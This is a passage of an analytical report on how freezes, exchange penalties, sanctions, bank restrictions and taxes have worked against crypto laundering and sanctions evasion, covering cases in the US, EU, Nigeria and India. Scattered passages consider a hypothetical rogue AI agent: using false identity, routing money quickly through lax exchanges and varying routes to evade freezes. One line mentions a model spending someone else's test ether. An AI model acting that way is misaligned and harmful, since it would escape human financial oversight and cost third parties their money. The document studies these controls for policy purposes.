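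He also claimed that 98% of THORChain's trading had nothing to do with crime. That is hard to reconcile with its trading after the Bitget hack, which totaled $678 million in two days, compared with $20 million to $60 million a day the week before. THORChain also earns fees on hackers' trades. TRM Labs put its income from the Binance hackers at up to $1 million.

### Where the money was in late November

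Four weeks after the theft, the hackers had used more than 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and about 55 services, according to Elliptic data cited in Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026). From 17 November they moved about 488,000 ether out of their main reserves and exchanged about 125,000 of it for bitcoin. They had also put at least 6,330 bitcoin, worth $389 million, through coinjoins, mixers that combine many people's coins in a single transaction. Howcroft gives a lower figure of $342 million.

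These amounts cannot simply be added up. Elliptic warned that the $600 million for THORChain may count some money more than once. The hackers also tend to swap their coins for bitcoin before mixing it, so the same money can appear in both totals. The dollar amounts also depend on the price of ether, which the reported values imply fell from about $2,270 at the start of November to $1,700 near the end.

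Elliptic judged that the hackers had not yet turned the vast majority of the stolen funds into cash. They would still need someone like an over-the-counter broker to do that. Another THORChain co-founder, who uses the name JP Thor, wrote that "it's not laundering if you can track where it went", but investigators can track money for months without being able to seize it, and each coinjoin makes it harder to follow. Redbord expected the laundering to last months or even years, and noted that North Korea could profit from the theft without cashing out much of it.

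On 12 November, the Justice Department announced that it had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion already frozen. The headline of Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) goes further than the department's announcement, since an order to restrain money only stops anyone from moving it. The government would normally file for forfeiture next, and a judge would then decide who has a legitimate claim. Binance has already replaced the stolen assets from profits and emergency funds.

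### When a targeted seizure fails

Nobody can freeze funds at an address they don't know about. The FBI's list contained no Tron addresses, although the hackers were moving money on Tron at the time. The Block traced one Ethereum address that received 2,804 ether and about 1 million USDT through Relay in about 80 minutes, then sent about $7.4 million to four new addresses. None of these five addresses was on the list. This was an easy case because Binance knew almost at once which withdrawals were thefts. If an AI agent earned its money by selling services, there would be no victim to report it. Even when OpenAI's own model spent a stranger's test ether, the company took three months to notice.

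Knowing the address does not help much if the asset has no issuer. Hackers took $1.5 billion, mainly in ether, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. *North Korean hackers steal record $1.5 billion in single crypto hack* (Lyngaas, 2025) reported that security experts helped recover about $43 million, less than 3%, in the first few days. The sharp contrast with the Binance case is due more to the type of asset stolen than to any improvement in policing.

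Stolen money can also move too quickly to freeze. Lyngaas reported that investigators usually have "mere minutes" to intercept it during laundering. The Binance hackers' main wallet for distributing funds on Tron paid out for 31 hours without pausing for longer than 46 minutes. When a service rejected deposits, new wallets automatically sent the money again. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson did not think AI agents were involved, because the same amounts and routes kept recurring. He thought people were making the decisions and scripts were doing the repetitive work. An agent able to write and run such scripts could presumably move money just as quickly, and might vary its routes more.

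Services that say they screen for stolen money can also fail to block it, and a refusal by one service only delays the money if others are still open. Relay checks addresses against outside risk data and its own blocklist, but it began processing swaps from the hackers' Solana wallet after the FBI had listed that wallet. Symbiosis, a bridge, admitted that its screening was built for normal traffic and had gaps. Many of the hackers' swaps on Chainflip failed, but the refunds went to fresh wallets and the hackers tried again.

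### Objections to freezes by issuers

An issuer can freeze an address without asking a judge or hearing from the owner. If it makes a mistake, an innocent person loses the use of the money and has to persuade a private company, perhaps in another country, to release it. The risk is greater when blocking extends from the thief's addresses to funds derived from them. The FBI's list included addresses "closely connected" to the hackers as well as those they operated. The market makers who bought the hackers' USDT may not have known where it came from, and freezing it after they bought it would shift part of Binance's loss onto them.

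The best argument for freezing funds before a court authorises it is speed. Most of the money left Binance in twenty minutes, and the Justice Department announced its court authorisation two weeks later. An issuer can also lift a mistaken freeze, whereas nobody can reverse a completed payment. In a theft from an exchange, the ledger shows that the tokens came from the victim, so the issuer does not need to know who the thief is. That matters here because the FBI's alert did not disclose the evidence for blaming North Korea.

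These replies justify an emergency freeze better than a long one. In mid-November, about $1.5 billion of the stolen money was still frozen, and no American court order had been announced. Few people had reason to complain, because the only obvious claimant was Binance. But a worker whose savings an issuer froze by mistake could not wait that long. Requiring a court to confirm the freeze by a deadline would answer much of the objection, although the court might struggle to trace and notify an anonymous owner in time.

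If funds were frozen by mistake in an effort to stop a rogue AI agent, those who had sold it something would be most at risk. A hosting company could accept stablecoins from the agent, provide the service, and then find the payment frozen. That would be unfair to a company that did not know its customer was a program, but the risk would also give hosts a reason to check whether their customers are programs.

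## Action against exchanges: Binance and Garantex

Unlike a stablecoin issuer, an exchange can block every coin its customers keep with it. Binance, the world's largest exchange, pools its customers' coins in shared wallets and records each customer's balance in a private ledger, according to OFAC (2023), the US Treasury's sanctions office. When two customers trade, Binance updates that ledger and nothing moves on a blockchain. Binance can therefore block all the coins in a customer's account, including bitcoin, by locking the account.

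Large exchanges also need banks, because customers want to pay in and withdraw ordinary money. In August 2018, Binance's chief compliance officer told a colleague that the company could not deal openly with Iran because sanctions affected its relationships with banks. Two months earlier, he had falsely assured a financial institution that Binance blocked internet connections from sanctioned countries.

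A government can fine an exchange, place inspectors inside it or seize its servers. The United States fined and supervised Binance, and took Garantex, a Russian exchange, offline.

### What Binance admitted

Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023 to violating sanctions, failing to guard against money laundering, and transmitting money without registering. Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and pleaded guilty to failing to guard against money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, customers could for years open an account and trade with only an email address. In August 2021, Binance began requiring identity checks for all customers, but it let those who had not passed one keep trading until May 2022.

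Binance also never filed a suspicious activity report, the notice that financial firms must send to the US Treasury when a payment looks criminal. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *Treasury Department Announces Largest Settlement in History and Severe Penalties Against Binance*, the exchange should have reported more than 100,000 transactions. Some related to ransomware, terrorist financing and child sexual abuse material.

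Binance's geographic controls were largely for show. In 2019 it opened a separate American exchange and announced that it would block Americans from the main one. But executives planned to help the biggest American customers re-register through offshore companies, and employees phoned such customers to encourage them to submit information suggesting they lived outside the United States. Zhao wanted a notice to hint to Americans that they could disguise their location. Customers who connected from a sanctioned country could also keep trading if their identity documents came from elsewhere.

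Binance's software matched buyers with sellers only by price and time, so trades between its American and Iranian users were inevitable. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than $898 million in such trades between January 2018 and May 2022. OFAC counted 1,667,153 transactions worth about $706 million. Its total was lower even though it covered a longer period and also included Syria, Cuba, North Korea and occupied parts of Ukraine, so the two agencies must have used different methods.

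OFAC acknowledged that trades between Americans and users in sanctioned places made up less than 0.0028% of Binance's volume and earned it at most a few hundred thousand dollars. That percentage covers only the trades that OFAC identified as sanctions violations and leaves out ordinary crime, so it does not show that the penalty was excessive. Binance could not have known how much of its trade was criminal, because it asked users for only an email address.

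### The penalty and the monitors

Binance agreed to forfeit about $2.51 billion and pay a criminal fine of about $1.81 billion, or $4.316 billion in all. That was roughly 2.7 times the profit of more than $1.6 billion it had made from American users. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced a penalty of $3.4 billion, and OFAC announced one of $969 million. The agencies credited some of the same payments to more than one settlement, so these penalties cannot simply be added to the $4.316 billion. OFAC, for example, treated almost $899 million of its penalty as paid through the Justice Department.

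The settlements also required Binance to accept monitors, independent outsiders who inspect a firm and report to the government on whether it is keeping its promises. The Justice Department required a monitor for three years and FinCEN required one for five, and OFAC also relied on the five-year monitor. DL News reported that FinCEN's monitor could request virtually any document and question any employee about compliance. Binance also had to leave the United States completely. If it failed to meet its obligations, it risked a suspended $150 million penalty, according to a Treasury statement published by the IRS, and OFAC reserved the right to seek much more.

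By the time of the settlement, Binance had begun requiring every customer to pass an identity check and periodically reviewing riskier customers. It also blocked connections by location, hired outside firms to screen customers and transactions, and rechecked all active users against sanctions lists. These measures addressed the failures it had admitted. But when OFAC gave Binance credit for them, the new monitors had not yet tested them, and Binance had earlier claimed to have controls that did not exist.

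### Binance since the settlement

Zhao spent four months in jail. President Donald Trump pardoned him in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Sees Wave of Senior Compliance Staff Departures* (2026). Binance's own obligations remained in force. By April 2026, several senior employees who handled sanctions, investigations and financial crime had left, and the chief compliance officer reportedly wanted to leave too. Binance attributed the departures to natural turnover and performance management.

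The Treasury wrote to Binance on 19 April 2026 to ask for records and employee interviews, after media reports that the Iranian government had moved money through the exchange. Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026) quotes the company promising the monitor full cooperation, so at least one monitorship was still running that spring. In June, a group of Senate Democrats asked the Treasury and the Justice Department for an update on their oversight, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*. The senators also cited reports that Binance had ties to members of the Trump administration.

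In September, federal prosecutors in Manhattan sought the forfeiture of $61 million that they said came from black-market Iranian oil and had passed through Binance. Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, then confirmed that officials were reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 agreement. The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal* notes that the officials had not accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing. If officials find a breach, they could revive the old charges and seek billions of dollars more.

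The newest allegation concerns a Binance executive whom investigators had flagged in drug-trafficking cases. *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to company records, Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed him and referred its findings to the Justice Department.

None of this shows whether the new controls work. An exchange with better controls discovers more misconduct, and Binance says that more than 1,500 people, about a quarter of its workforce, work on compliance. Duva also praised Binance's help against international scams. Data on how many customers failed the new identity checks and where they went would be more informative.

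### Garantex under sanctions

Garantex began in Estonia in 2019 but in practice operated from Moscow's business district, where it became Russia's largest service for turning roubles into cryptocurrency. In 2022 the United States imposed sanctions that barred Americans from dealing with Garantex and gave foreign firms with American business a reason to avoid it. Customers with roubles to exchange could still use it.

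Garantex traded for almost three more years. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists put its transactions at $96 billion, at least $1.3 billion of them linked to crime, according to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* reports more than $100 billion for the period under sanctions alone. The two figures conflict, but either would mean that sanctions left Garantex with a very large business.

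In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities shut Garantex down. They seized its servers and blocked its web domains, while Tether froze USDT in the exchange's wallets. The Justice Department charged Garantex's technical administrator and commercial director with offences that carry up to 20 years in prison. Indian police detained the administrator, who died in custody that August.

### How customers moved to Grinex

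Garantex's replacement, Grinex, had been set up in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, about three months before the seizure, according to a TRM Labs analysis summarised by CryptoPotato. In early 2025, funds began moving from Garantex's wallets into A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble. After the seizure, Telegram channels connected to Garantex directed customers to Grinex, which gave them A7A5 credits equal to their frozen balances.

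Tether's freeze remained in place, but the customers' balances were only entries in Garantex's records, and Grinex could copy them into its own. These credits had value only if Grinex or its backers had the money to honour them. If they did, the freeze moved the loss from the customers to the people behind the exchange.

A7A5 also reduced the risk of another freeze, because its issuer, Old Vector, is under US sanctions and has little reason to block an address at the US government's request. The US Treasury said that the token was developed for customers of A7, a Russian firm whose cross-border payment platforms help users avoid sanctions. The Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned Russian-linked crypto exchange halts operations after $13 million cyberattack* links A7 to the Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and to Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian bank. To pay foreign suppliers who do not want A7A5,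 users still need an exchange where they can swap it for a more widely accepted coin.

The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, and Britain and the EU did the same that year. Grinex kept operating until it went offline on 15 April 2026. The next day it announced that hackers had stolen more than 1 billion roubles, about $13 million, and that it had suspended operations. It blamed foreign intelligence services but offered no evidence, and The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim. TRM Labs found that TokenSpot, a possible front for Garantex, had gone offline on the same day as Grinex, and that money from Grinex and TokenSpot had reached the same address.

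The stated reason for Grinex's closure was a theft, not sanctions. Other services remained. Transparency International Russia, an anti-corruption group, says former Garantex executives built a network that includes Grinex, Exved, MKAN Coin and Indefiti.

### Why Binance gave in and Garantex did not

Binance had a lawful business to protect. It needed banks, earned a large profit from Americans and wanted to keep serving customers around the world, so at first it pretended to comply. It accepted monitors and pleaded guilty only when threatened with prosecution, but even then it had much more to gain by staying open than by defying the United States.

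Garantex had lost access to the lawful market in 2022. Customers who stayed after that knew they were using a sanctioned exchange, and some presumably came for that reason. A fine would have had little effect because the company had no intention of paying it. The authorities had to seize its servers and arrest its managers, which they could do only where a government was willing to help.

A rogue AI agent would now need a false or borrowed identity to use Binance. An exchange like Garantex might not care who its customer was, but the agent could lose its coins there to the operators, a police seizure or thieves. It would therefore do better to move money through such an exchange quickly than to store it there.

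### The EU bans dealings with a whole class

The EU at first responded to Garantex by sanctioning specific targets. It listed the exchange in February 2025, and in October its 19th package of sanctions against Russia became the first to ban a specific token, according to CVJ.CH's *EU-Sanktionspaket gegen Russland trifft Krypto-Dienste ganzer Drittstaaten*. The 20th package, adopted on 23 April 2026, banned dealings with all Russian crypto providers.

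The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) bans dealings with any cryptocurrency service provider established in Russia, and the use of any platform established there for transferring or exchanging cryptocurrency. The Council reasoned that listing more individual providers or decentralised platforms would probably "result in the setting-up of new ones", because Garantex's activities moved to other entities in Russia after the EU listed it. The ban is in a new Article 5bb and has applied since 24 May 2026, according to the law firm Roschier's summary, *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package*. Article 5ba adds the rouble stablecoin RUBx and Russia's planned digital rouble to the list of forbidden currencies.

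The rule covers any platform "established in Russia", even one that is not named on a list, so European firms have to find out where a platform is based. TRM Labs' *EU adopts 20th sanctions package on Russia* points out that this includes new platforms. The European Commission (2026) says the ban also covers decentralised platforms, though it may be hard to tell where these are established because a smart contract has no registered office.

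The rule would not have covered Grinex, which was registered in Kyrgyzstan, so the EU had to list it by name. The 20th package named another Kyrgyz company that ran an exchange for A7A5. In July 2026 the 21st package banned transactions with 14 platforms in Georgia, Panama, the United Arab Emirates, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus, as The Messenger's *EU Sanctions 14 Crypto Platforms, Georgian Oil Refinery* (2026) reports. It also allowed the EU to ban dealings with all cryptocurrency services in a third country that hosts providers that help Russia avoid sanctions. In November the Commission proposed a 22nd package with further restrictions on platforms, according to CoinLab's *EU Proposes 22nd Russia Sanctions Package Hitting Banks, Crypto* (2026).

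Each extension also covers more firms that have done nothing wrong. Russia's newly licensed companies may sell bitcoin, ether and USDT to the public, with an annual limit of about $3,700 for small investors (Joshua, 2026, *Russia’s Crypto Law Goes LIVE Today, Licensed Trading Begins*). Europeans may not deal with any of these companies, even those that screen every customer. The EU would answer that it cannot tell an honest new provider from the next Garantex quickly enough. That argument is reasonable for a country whose government promotes cryptocurrency as a way round sanctions, but weaker when applied to every provider in a third country because of what a few have done.

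The clearest change since then is that large foreign exchanges have left Russia. In October 2026, Bitget and MEXC stopped serving customers in Russia and Belarus, citing international regulatory requirements. Bitget barred new trades from 18 October and gave customers until 26 October to withdraw their assets (The Moscow Times, *Crypto Exchanges Bitget, MEXC End Services for Customers in Russia and Belarus*, 2026). KuCoin, which claims about 45 million users worldwide, followed on 29 October (The Moscow Times, *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus*, 2026).

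The class ban may not have caused these departures, because it forbids Europeans to deal with Russian providers, and these are foreign providers dropping Russian customers. The exchanges may have been more afraid of being sanctioned themselves. The EU had named 14 platforms in July, and Britain had imposed sanctions in May on HTX, a large exchange formerly called Huobi, over alleged links to A7 and Garantex, according to Lider's *Europska Unija udara na Rusiju s dosad najstrožim kripto mjerama*. Another possible cause is Russia's new licensing law, which took effect just before the departures. Ordinary customers lost access along with anyone evading sanctions, and some of them will presumably move to smaller exchanges that have less to lose from being sanctioned.

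### What happened to the illicit money

Garantex's trading stopped, but much of it may have moved elsewhere. TRM Labs estimated that suspicious wallets received $158 billion in 2025, the year of the seizure, a sharp increase. A7A5 accounted for about $72 billion and wallets linked to A7 for another $39 billion, together about 70% of the total.

These figures suggest that the takedown did not stop Russian sanctions evasion, but they are a poor measure of how much moved from Garantex. TRM Labs attributed part of the overall rise to better tracking. A7A5 was also built for companies trading across borders, some of which may never have used Garantex. Incoming value counts transfers, so the same token can be counted each time it changes hands. Defence24's *EU's 20th sanctions round targets crypto, shadow fleet and third-country loopholes* gives a reported figure of only about $11 billion for Russian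 foreign trade settled through cryptocurrency in 2025.

Blockchain-analysis firms are the only source for most of these volumes. They decide which addresses belong to Garantex, Grinex or A7, usually with methods that outsiders cannot fully check, and they sell screening tools to the companies that must obey the sanctions. Their estimates may be right, but one firm's total is not an official statistic. The same applies to Global Ledger's estimate, cited by Lider, that HTX handled about $21 billion in "high-risk" transactions over five years.

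The evidence that Grinex succeeded Garantex is stronger than the evidence of how much money moved from one to the other. The US Treasury, Transparency International Russia and TRM Labs all linked the two exchanges, though they may have relied on some of the same blockchain data. Comparing fees and payout times before and after the March 2025 seizure would help show what it achieved. If Grinex charged more than Garantex or took longer to pay out, the seizure made evasion more expensive or slower even for customers who moved.

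## Bank restrictions in Nigeria and India

Cryptocurrency exchanges depend on banks, so a government can cut them off from most customers by telling banks not to serve the exchanges. This doesn't require a law on cryptocurrency, and owning and sending it stays legal. The central bank already supervises the banks that have to obey.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), imposed such a rule in April 2018, and the Central Bank of Nigeria did so in February 2021. India's Supreme Court struck down India's rule in 2020, and Nigeria withdrew its own in December 2023. India later tried a milder measure, a tax on every trade.

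### How trade moves to private bank transfers

When banks refuse transfers to exchanges, an exchange can stop handling ordinary money and only match buyers with sellers. *Internet and Mobile Association of India Versus Reserve Bank of India* (Ramasubramanian, 2020), the judgment that ended the RBI's restriction, quotes an RBI letter describing how Indian exchanges did this.

The exchange holds the seller's tokens in escrow until the buyer has paid. The buyer sends the money from her own bank account directly to the seller's, and the exchange then releases the tokens to her. Escrow makes it much safer to deal with a stranger, because the seller cannot take the money and keep the tokens.

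A bank may notice a professional trader whose account receives dozens of payments a day from strangers, but it would struggle to tell an occasional buyer's payment from rent or a repaid loan. The authorities also lose a source of information when trade leaves the exchanges' bank accounts. In 2015, FATF advised countries considering a prohibition to ask whether it would drive payments underground, beyond the reach of anti-money-laundering controls.

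### Nigeria orders banks to close accounts

On 5 February 2021, the Central Bank of Nigeria told banks and other financial institutions to immediately close the accounts of any person or company that traded cryptocurrency or ran an exchange, according to the law firm Templars' *CBN Letter on Crypto FAQs Answered* (2021). *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) notes that many Nigerians have reported banks freezing their accounts over cryptocurrency.

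The central bank cited money laundering and terrorist financing. New Lines Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Cryptocurrency in Nigeria* adds political background. During protests against police brutality in 2020, the central bank suspended the accounts of people linked to the protests, who then raised donations in cryptocurrency. A few months after this failed attempt to cut off their money, the state imposed restrictions that applied to everyone.

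The order also undermined Nigeria's securities regulator, which wanted exchanges to apply for licences. A licence was of little use to a company that could not use a bank, as Templars' *Navigating the Regulatory Headwinds for Crypto Exchanges in Nigeria* (2024) explains. A May 2022 law then required cryptocurrency companies to check their customers and report suspicious transactions, while the central bank's order still gave customers a reason to avoid those companies. The central bank relented on 22 December 2023, when it issued guidelines for banks that open accounts for cryptocurrency companies.

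### Did Nigerians trade less?

The International Monetary Fund's *Stablecoins in Nigeria* (2026) concludes that activity shifted to less regulated channels, notably peer-to-peer platforms. One interviewee told S&P Global that after an initial shock, young people discovered peer-to-peer trading.

The volume figures are weaker evidence for this shift than they look. Adesina (2022), in *Nigeria's Bitcoin P2P trading surge by 16% since CBN enforced crypto ban*, reported that trading on Paxful and LocalBitcoins had reached $400 million. But according to DW, bitcoin trading in Nigeria had been growing by at least 19% a year since 2017, so the 16% growth could be the earlier trend continuing at a slightly slower rate.

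The increase was also small compared with the trade the order disrupted. If the $400 million is a yearly total, the two platforms gained about $55 million. Nigerians had reportedly traded more than $400 million on local exchanges in 2020, so even if the whole gain came from customers who lost access to an exchange, it would account for less than 14% of that trade.

The rest either stopped or moved to channels these figures do not cover. Adesina's total excludes Binance's peer-to-peer market and deals arranged in chat groups and settled in cash. Peer-to-peer figures can also overstate demand. A dealer who buys tokens and resells them the same day adds two trades to the total, although only one customer may have wanted the tokens.

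According to Ciobanu, Chainalysis found a much steeper rise in the total cryptocurrency that Nigerian users received, from $684 million in December 2020 to $2.4 billion in May 2021. The order did not stop Nigerians from using cryptocurrency. But bitcoin's price roughly doubled over those months and trading boomed worldwide, so much of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Ciobanu adds that analysts cannot trace many trades, so the true total was probably larger in both months.

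Cross-country studies find that bans reduce trading at first. *Crypto market responses to digital asset policies*, by Copestake, Furceri and Gonzalez-Dominguez, examined 116 countries between 2016 and 2021. Trading volume fell by up to 55% in the week after a government announced a ban. The fall lasted into the next quarter only for the strictest bans, mainly because institutions traded less. Institutions are the customers most likely to obey because they can lose their licences. Jangirala, Verma and colleagues compared 45 countries and found that bans reduced bitcoin trading more than any other policy did. Neither study provides much evidence about users who have no licence and a strong reason to keep trading.

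### Binance and the fall of the naira

Nigeria let its currency, the naira, trade more freely from June 2023, and by February 2024 the naira had lost about two thirds of its official value against the dollar. According to New Lines Magazine, one of the president's special advisers wrote that the "bleeding of our currency" would continue unless Nigeria banned cryptocurrency. In February, the government had telecom companies block the websites of Binance and other exchanges.

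Nigeria also detained two Binance executives who had come to Abuja for talks. Nadeem Anjarwalla, the company's manager for Africa, escaped in March, and Binance closed its naira market the same month. Tigran Gambaryan, an American who led its work on financial crime, stood trial for money laundering until prosecutors dropped the charges in October. In February 2025, Nigeria sued Binance for $81.5 billion, nearly all of it for economic damage the government said the company had caused.

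Cryptocurrency trading can weaken a currency. In *Crypto as a Marketplace for Capital Flight*, Graf von Luckner, Koepke and Sgherri (2024) explain that it matches people who cannot get foreign currency with people who can. For example, a Nigerian working abroad might buy USDT with dollars and sell it for naira to an importer in Lagos, who pays more than the official rate. The dollars never reach a Nigerian bank, so the official market has fewer of them. Nairametrics' *IMF flags cross-border crypto risks for Nigeria as global market surges* (2025) adds that such trades widen the gap between the official and street rates, which gives more people a reason to leave the official market.

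The IMF's *Regulating the Crypto Market in Nigeria* (2025) lists undetected capital outflows and currency speculation among the risks of cryptocurrency. According to CoinGeek's *Digital assets threaten Nigeria monetary stability*, the IMF believes that Nigerians have used stablecoins to speculate against the naira since 2023, when rates on cryptocurrency exchanges moved far from the official rate.

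But people also buy stablecoins because their currency is already falling. In its 2026 paper, the IMF says that depreciation, high inflation and a shortage of foreign exchange increased Nigerian demand for dollar-linked assets in 2023 and 2024. In many countries, people pay more for bitcoin in peer-to-peer trades shortly before the official exchange rate falls, but this timing alone doesn't show whether their purchases pushed the rate down or they expected it to fall.

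The naira's movements after Binance left are a better, though rough, test of whether Binance caused its fall. The naira recovered in March and April 2024, but the central bank had just raised its interest rate by six percentage points. By the summer, the naira was back near its February level even though Binance's naira market was still closed. So Binance was probably not the main cause of the fall. Cryptocurrency trading as a whole may still have made the fall worse, since traders could have moved to other platforms.

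Nigeria has since chosen to supervise exchanges. Its Investments and Securities Act, signed in March 2025, treats digital assets as securities and puts the companies that trade them under the securities regulator.

### India's circular of 2018

On 6 April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued a circular that barred banks and other firms it regulates from dealing in cryptocurrency or helping anyone else do so. They could not open accounts for exchanges, lend against tokens or handle payments for buying and selling them. The circular gave them three months to stop serving existing cryptocurrency customers. Three of the affected exchanges had about 1.7 million verified users in total, who traded roughly 50 billion rupees a month, then worth about $770 million.

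Zebpay, a large exchange, closed its Indian business that September, and Koinex closed in June 2019. Others switched to escrowed peer-to-peer trading.

At least one bank did more than the circular required. When the exchange company Discidium Internet Labs asked to close its account at the Central Bank of India, a commercial bank despite its name, the bank froze about 120 million rupees. The RBI told the Supreme Court that it had not ordered the freeze, and the court made the RBI instruct the bank to release the money with interest.

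### How the Supreme Court judged the circular

The exchanges, their founders and some traders relied on a constitutional right to carry on any occupation, trade or business. Ramasubramanian, writing for a bench of three judges, held that hobby traders could not claim this right. Professional traders could, but they still had ways to continue, such as swapping one coin for another or spending tokens with anyone who accepted them. Only the exchanges had no alternative. The circular had nearly wiped them out even though running one was legal, so the RBI had a heavy burden to show that the public interest required the circular.

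The judgment uses a four-part proportionality test. The measure must have a proper purpose and be rationally connected to it. There must also be no less invasive alternative, and the purpose must be important enough to justify limiting the right.

The RBI said it was protecting the banking system. The judges accepted that it could act before any damage occurred, and that courts should give a central bank's decisions some deference. But banks had served exchanges for years, and the RBI had not found that any bank suffered a loss as a result. The RBI cited a 20 billion rupee cryptocurrency fraud and the danger of terrorist financing. Those are harms to consumers and the public, whereas the court wanted at least some evidence of damage to the institutions the RBI regulates.

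On milder measures, the judges quoted a 2018 European Parliament report that opposed cutting the whole industry off from banks and preferred rules against money laundering and tax evasion. A committee of Indian ministries had also drafted a bill to permit trading at recognised exchanges, with a registry of all holdings and transactions. The committee thought a ban might be extreme and might make it harder for investigators to track illegal activity.

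The RBI had not considered such alternatives before it issued the circular. When the court made it respond in 2019, the RBI rejected proposed safeguards including electronic identity checks, trading only with approved addresses, minimum capital and insurance. It argued, for example, that requiring more capital would not make transactions easier to trace. The judges chose not to examine these answers closely. The judgment therefore does not establish that milder measures would have worked, and it depends mostly on the lack of evidence of harm.

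The strongest point on the other side was that the same committee reversed its position in February 2019 and recommended a total ban, which would have covered even holding cryptocurrency. The judges took this reversal as a sign that the government had not decided what it wanted. The RBI also repeatedly said that it had not prohibited cryptocurrency, which made it harder to justify destroying the businesses that traded it. The court set the circular aside on 4 March 2020.

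A central bank could fairly object that waiting until a bank is damaged means acting too late. The judgment leaves some room for earlier action, because it requires only some sign of harm and because Indian courts defer much more to a law passed by parliament than to an agency's order. A circular meant to stop rogue AI agents would face the same evidence requirement, perhaps before any agent had caused much damage.

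### A tax on every trade

In February 2022, India announced two taxes on cryptocurrency. From April, traders owed 30% of their profits and could not subtract their losses. From July, 1% of the value of each sale above 10,000 rupees (about $120) went to the tax office in advance. According to the Income Tax Department's *TDS on payment for the transfer of virtual digital assets*, day traders owe the deduction every time they close a trade. The government wanted to discourage speculation and make trades easier to trace.

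The 1% deduction can take more from a trader than the 30% tax because it applies to the whole sale and not just the profit. *Taxes and Takedowns* (Gautam and Sharma, 2024) models a market maker with 1 million rupees who turns that money over 200 times a month. Half of the resulting 200 million rupees in trades are sales, so the deduction withholds 1 million rupees, equal to the market maker's entire capital. At a profit margin of 0.1%, the market maker earns 100,000 rupees that month. Any excess tax is refunded, but money withheld in the first month can take almost 18 months to return.

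Real market makers can protect themselves by charging more. Gautam and Sharma found an average gap between buying and selling prices of 1.94% on three Indian exchanges, compared with 0.09% on nine foreign ones. An Indian who bought $100 of tokens and immediately sold them would lose almost $2 on the Indian exchanges and about 9 cents on the foreign ones, before fees and taxes. Thin trading on Indian exchanges also widens the gap and may explain some of the difference.

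The two taxes began three months apart, so we can see which one drove customers away. These are Gautam and Sharma's figures for trading volume, with the weeks before the announcement set to 100.

| Period | Three Indian exchanges | Nine foreign exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement (27 December 2021 to January 2022) | 100 | 100 |
| Taxes announced (February to March 2022) | 110 | 63 |
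| 30% tax in force (April to June 2022) | 35 | 26 |
| 1% deduction added (July 2022 to January 2023) | 8 | 21 |
| Both taxes in force (February to 27 December 2023) | 5 | 9 |
| Website blocks ordered (28 December 2023 to 11 January 2024) | 11 | 20 |
| Websites blocked (12 January to 18 March 2024) | 12 | 17 |

Gautam and Sharma write that Indian exchanges lost almost 92% of their volume to foreign markets. Their own figures contradict this, because trading on the foreign exchanges also fell, by 79%, as cryptocurrency prices collapsed over the same period. If Indian exchanges had followed the same trend, they would have kept 21% of their volume. They kept about 8%, which is about 60% less, and only that extra loss needs an explanation specific to India.

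The 1% deduction from each trade is the most likely cause. Under the 30% tax on profits alone, trading volume held up slightly better on Indian exchanges than on foreign ones. After the deduction began, Indian volume fell by a further 78%, compared with 20% abroad. The comparison is imperfect because India's financial crime agency temporarily froze the bank balances of WazirX, one of the three Indian exchanges, in August 2022. Even so, the deduction seems to have driven away more business than the tax.

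### Estimates of the trade that moved abroad

Most estimates come from the Esya Centre, a technology think tank in New Delhi. In its first, made with help from the tax information service Taxsutra, the Esya Centre (2022) estimated that $3.85 billion of trading had moved to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022, according to Forkast.

*Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023) gives a much larger estimate, which Gautam and Sharma summarise as more than 3.5 trillion rupees (about $42 billion) of trade on foreign exchanges, or over 90% of all trading by Indians. Business Today's *Up to 5 million crypto users shifted to offshore trading platforms* (2023) adds that the government collected 2.58 billion rupees from the deduction and failed to collect 34.93 billion. The uncollected tax is almost exactly 1% of the estimated foreign trade. That calculation assumes that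 people would have traded just as often if they had to pay the tax, which is hard to believe given the collapse in trading on Indian exchanges.

Later estimates of the lost tax are even larger. ThePrint cited a December 2024 Esya report that put the loss at more than 60 billion rupees since July 2022. *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions* (Singh, 2025) cites 110 billion rupees from a report backed by CoinDCX, an Indian exchange.

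Indian exchanges, which would gain from a lower deduction, have ties to much of this research. Their trade body, the Bharat Web3 Association, helped with the survey for Gautam's report and supplied data for Gautam and Sharma's. This is no reason to dismiss the research, since the industry has the best data on its own customers, but what those customers do abroad is mostly inferred. Gautam and Sharma estimate that Indians hold $13.4 billion on exchanges, only 9% of it on Indian ones. They assume that the number of Indians who visit a foreign exchange's website indicates how much Indians keep there. Their estimate of foreign holdings would be too low if visitors disguise their location, and too high if many only look at prices.

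### Website blocks and registration

On 28 December 2023, the Indian government decided to block the websites of nine foreign crypto exchanges, including Binance and KuCoin, and the blocks took effect on 12 January. Some trade appears to have returned to Indian exchanges. After the blocks, volume was about 2.6 times its 2023 level on Indian exchanges and 1.9 times on foreign ones. Indian exchanges thus gained nearly 40% relative to foreign ones, but from a very low base.

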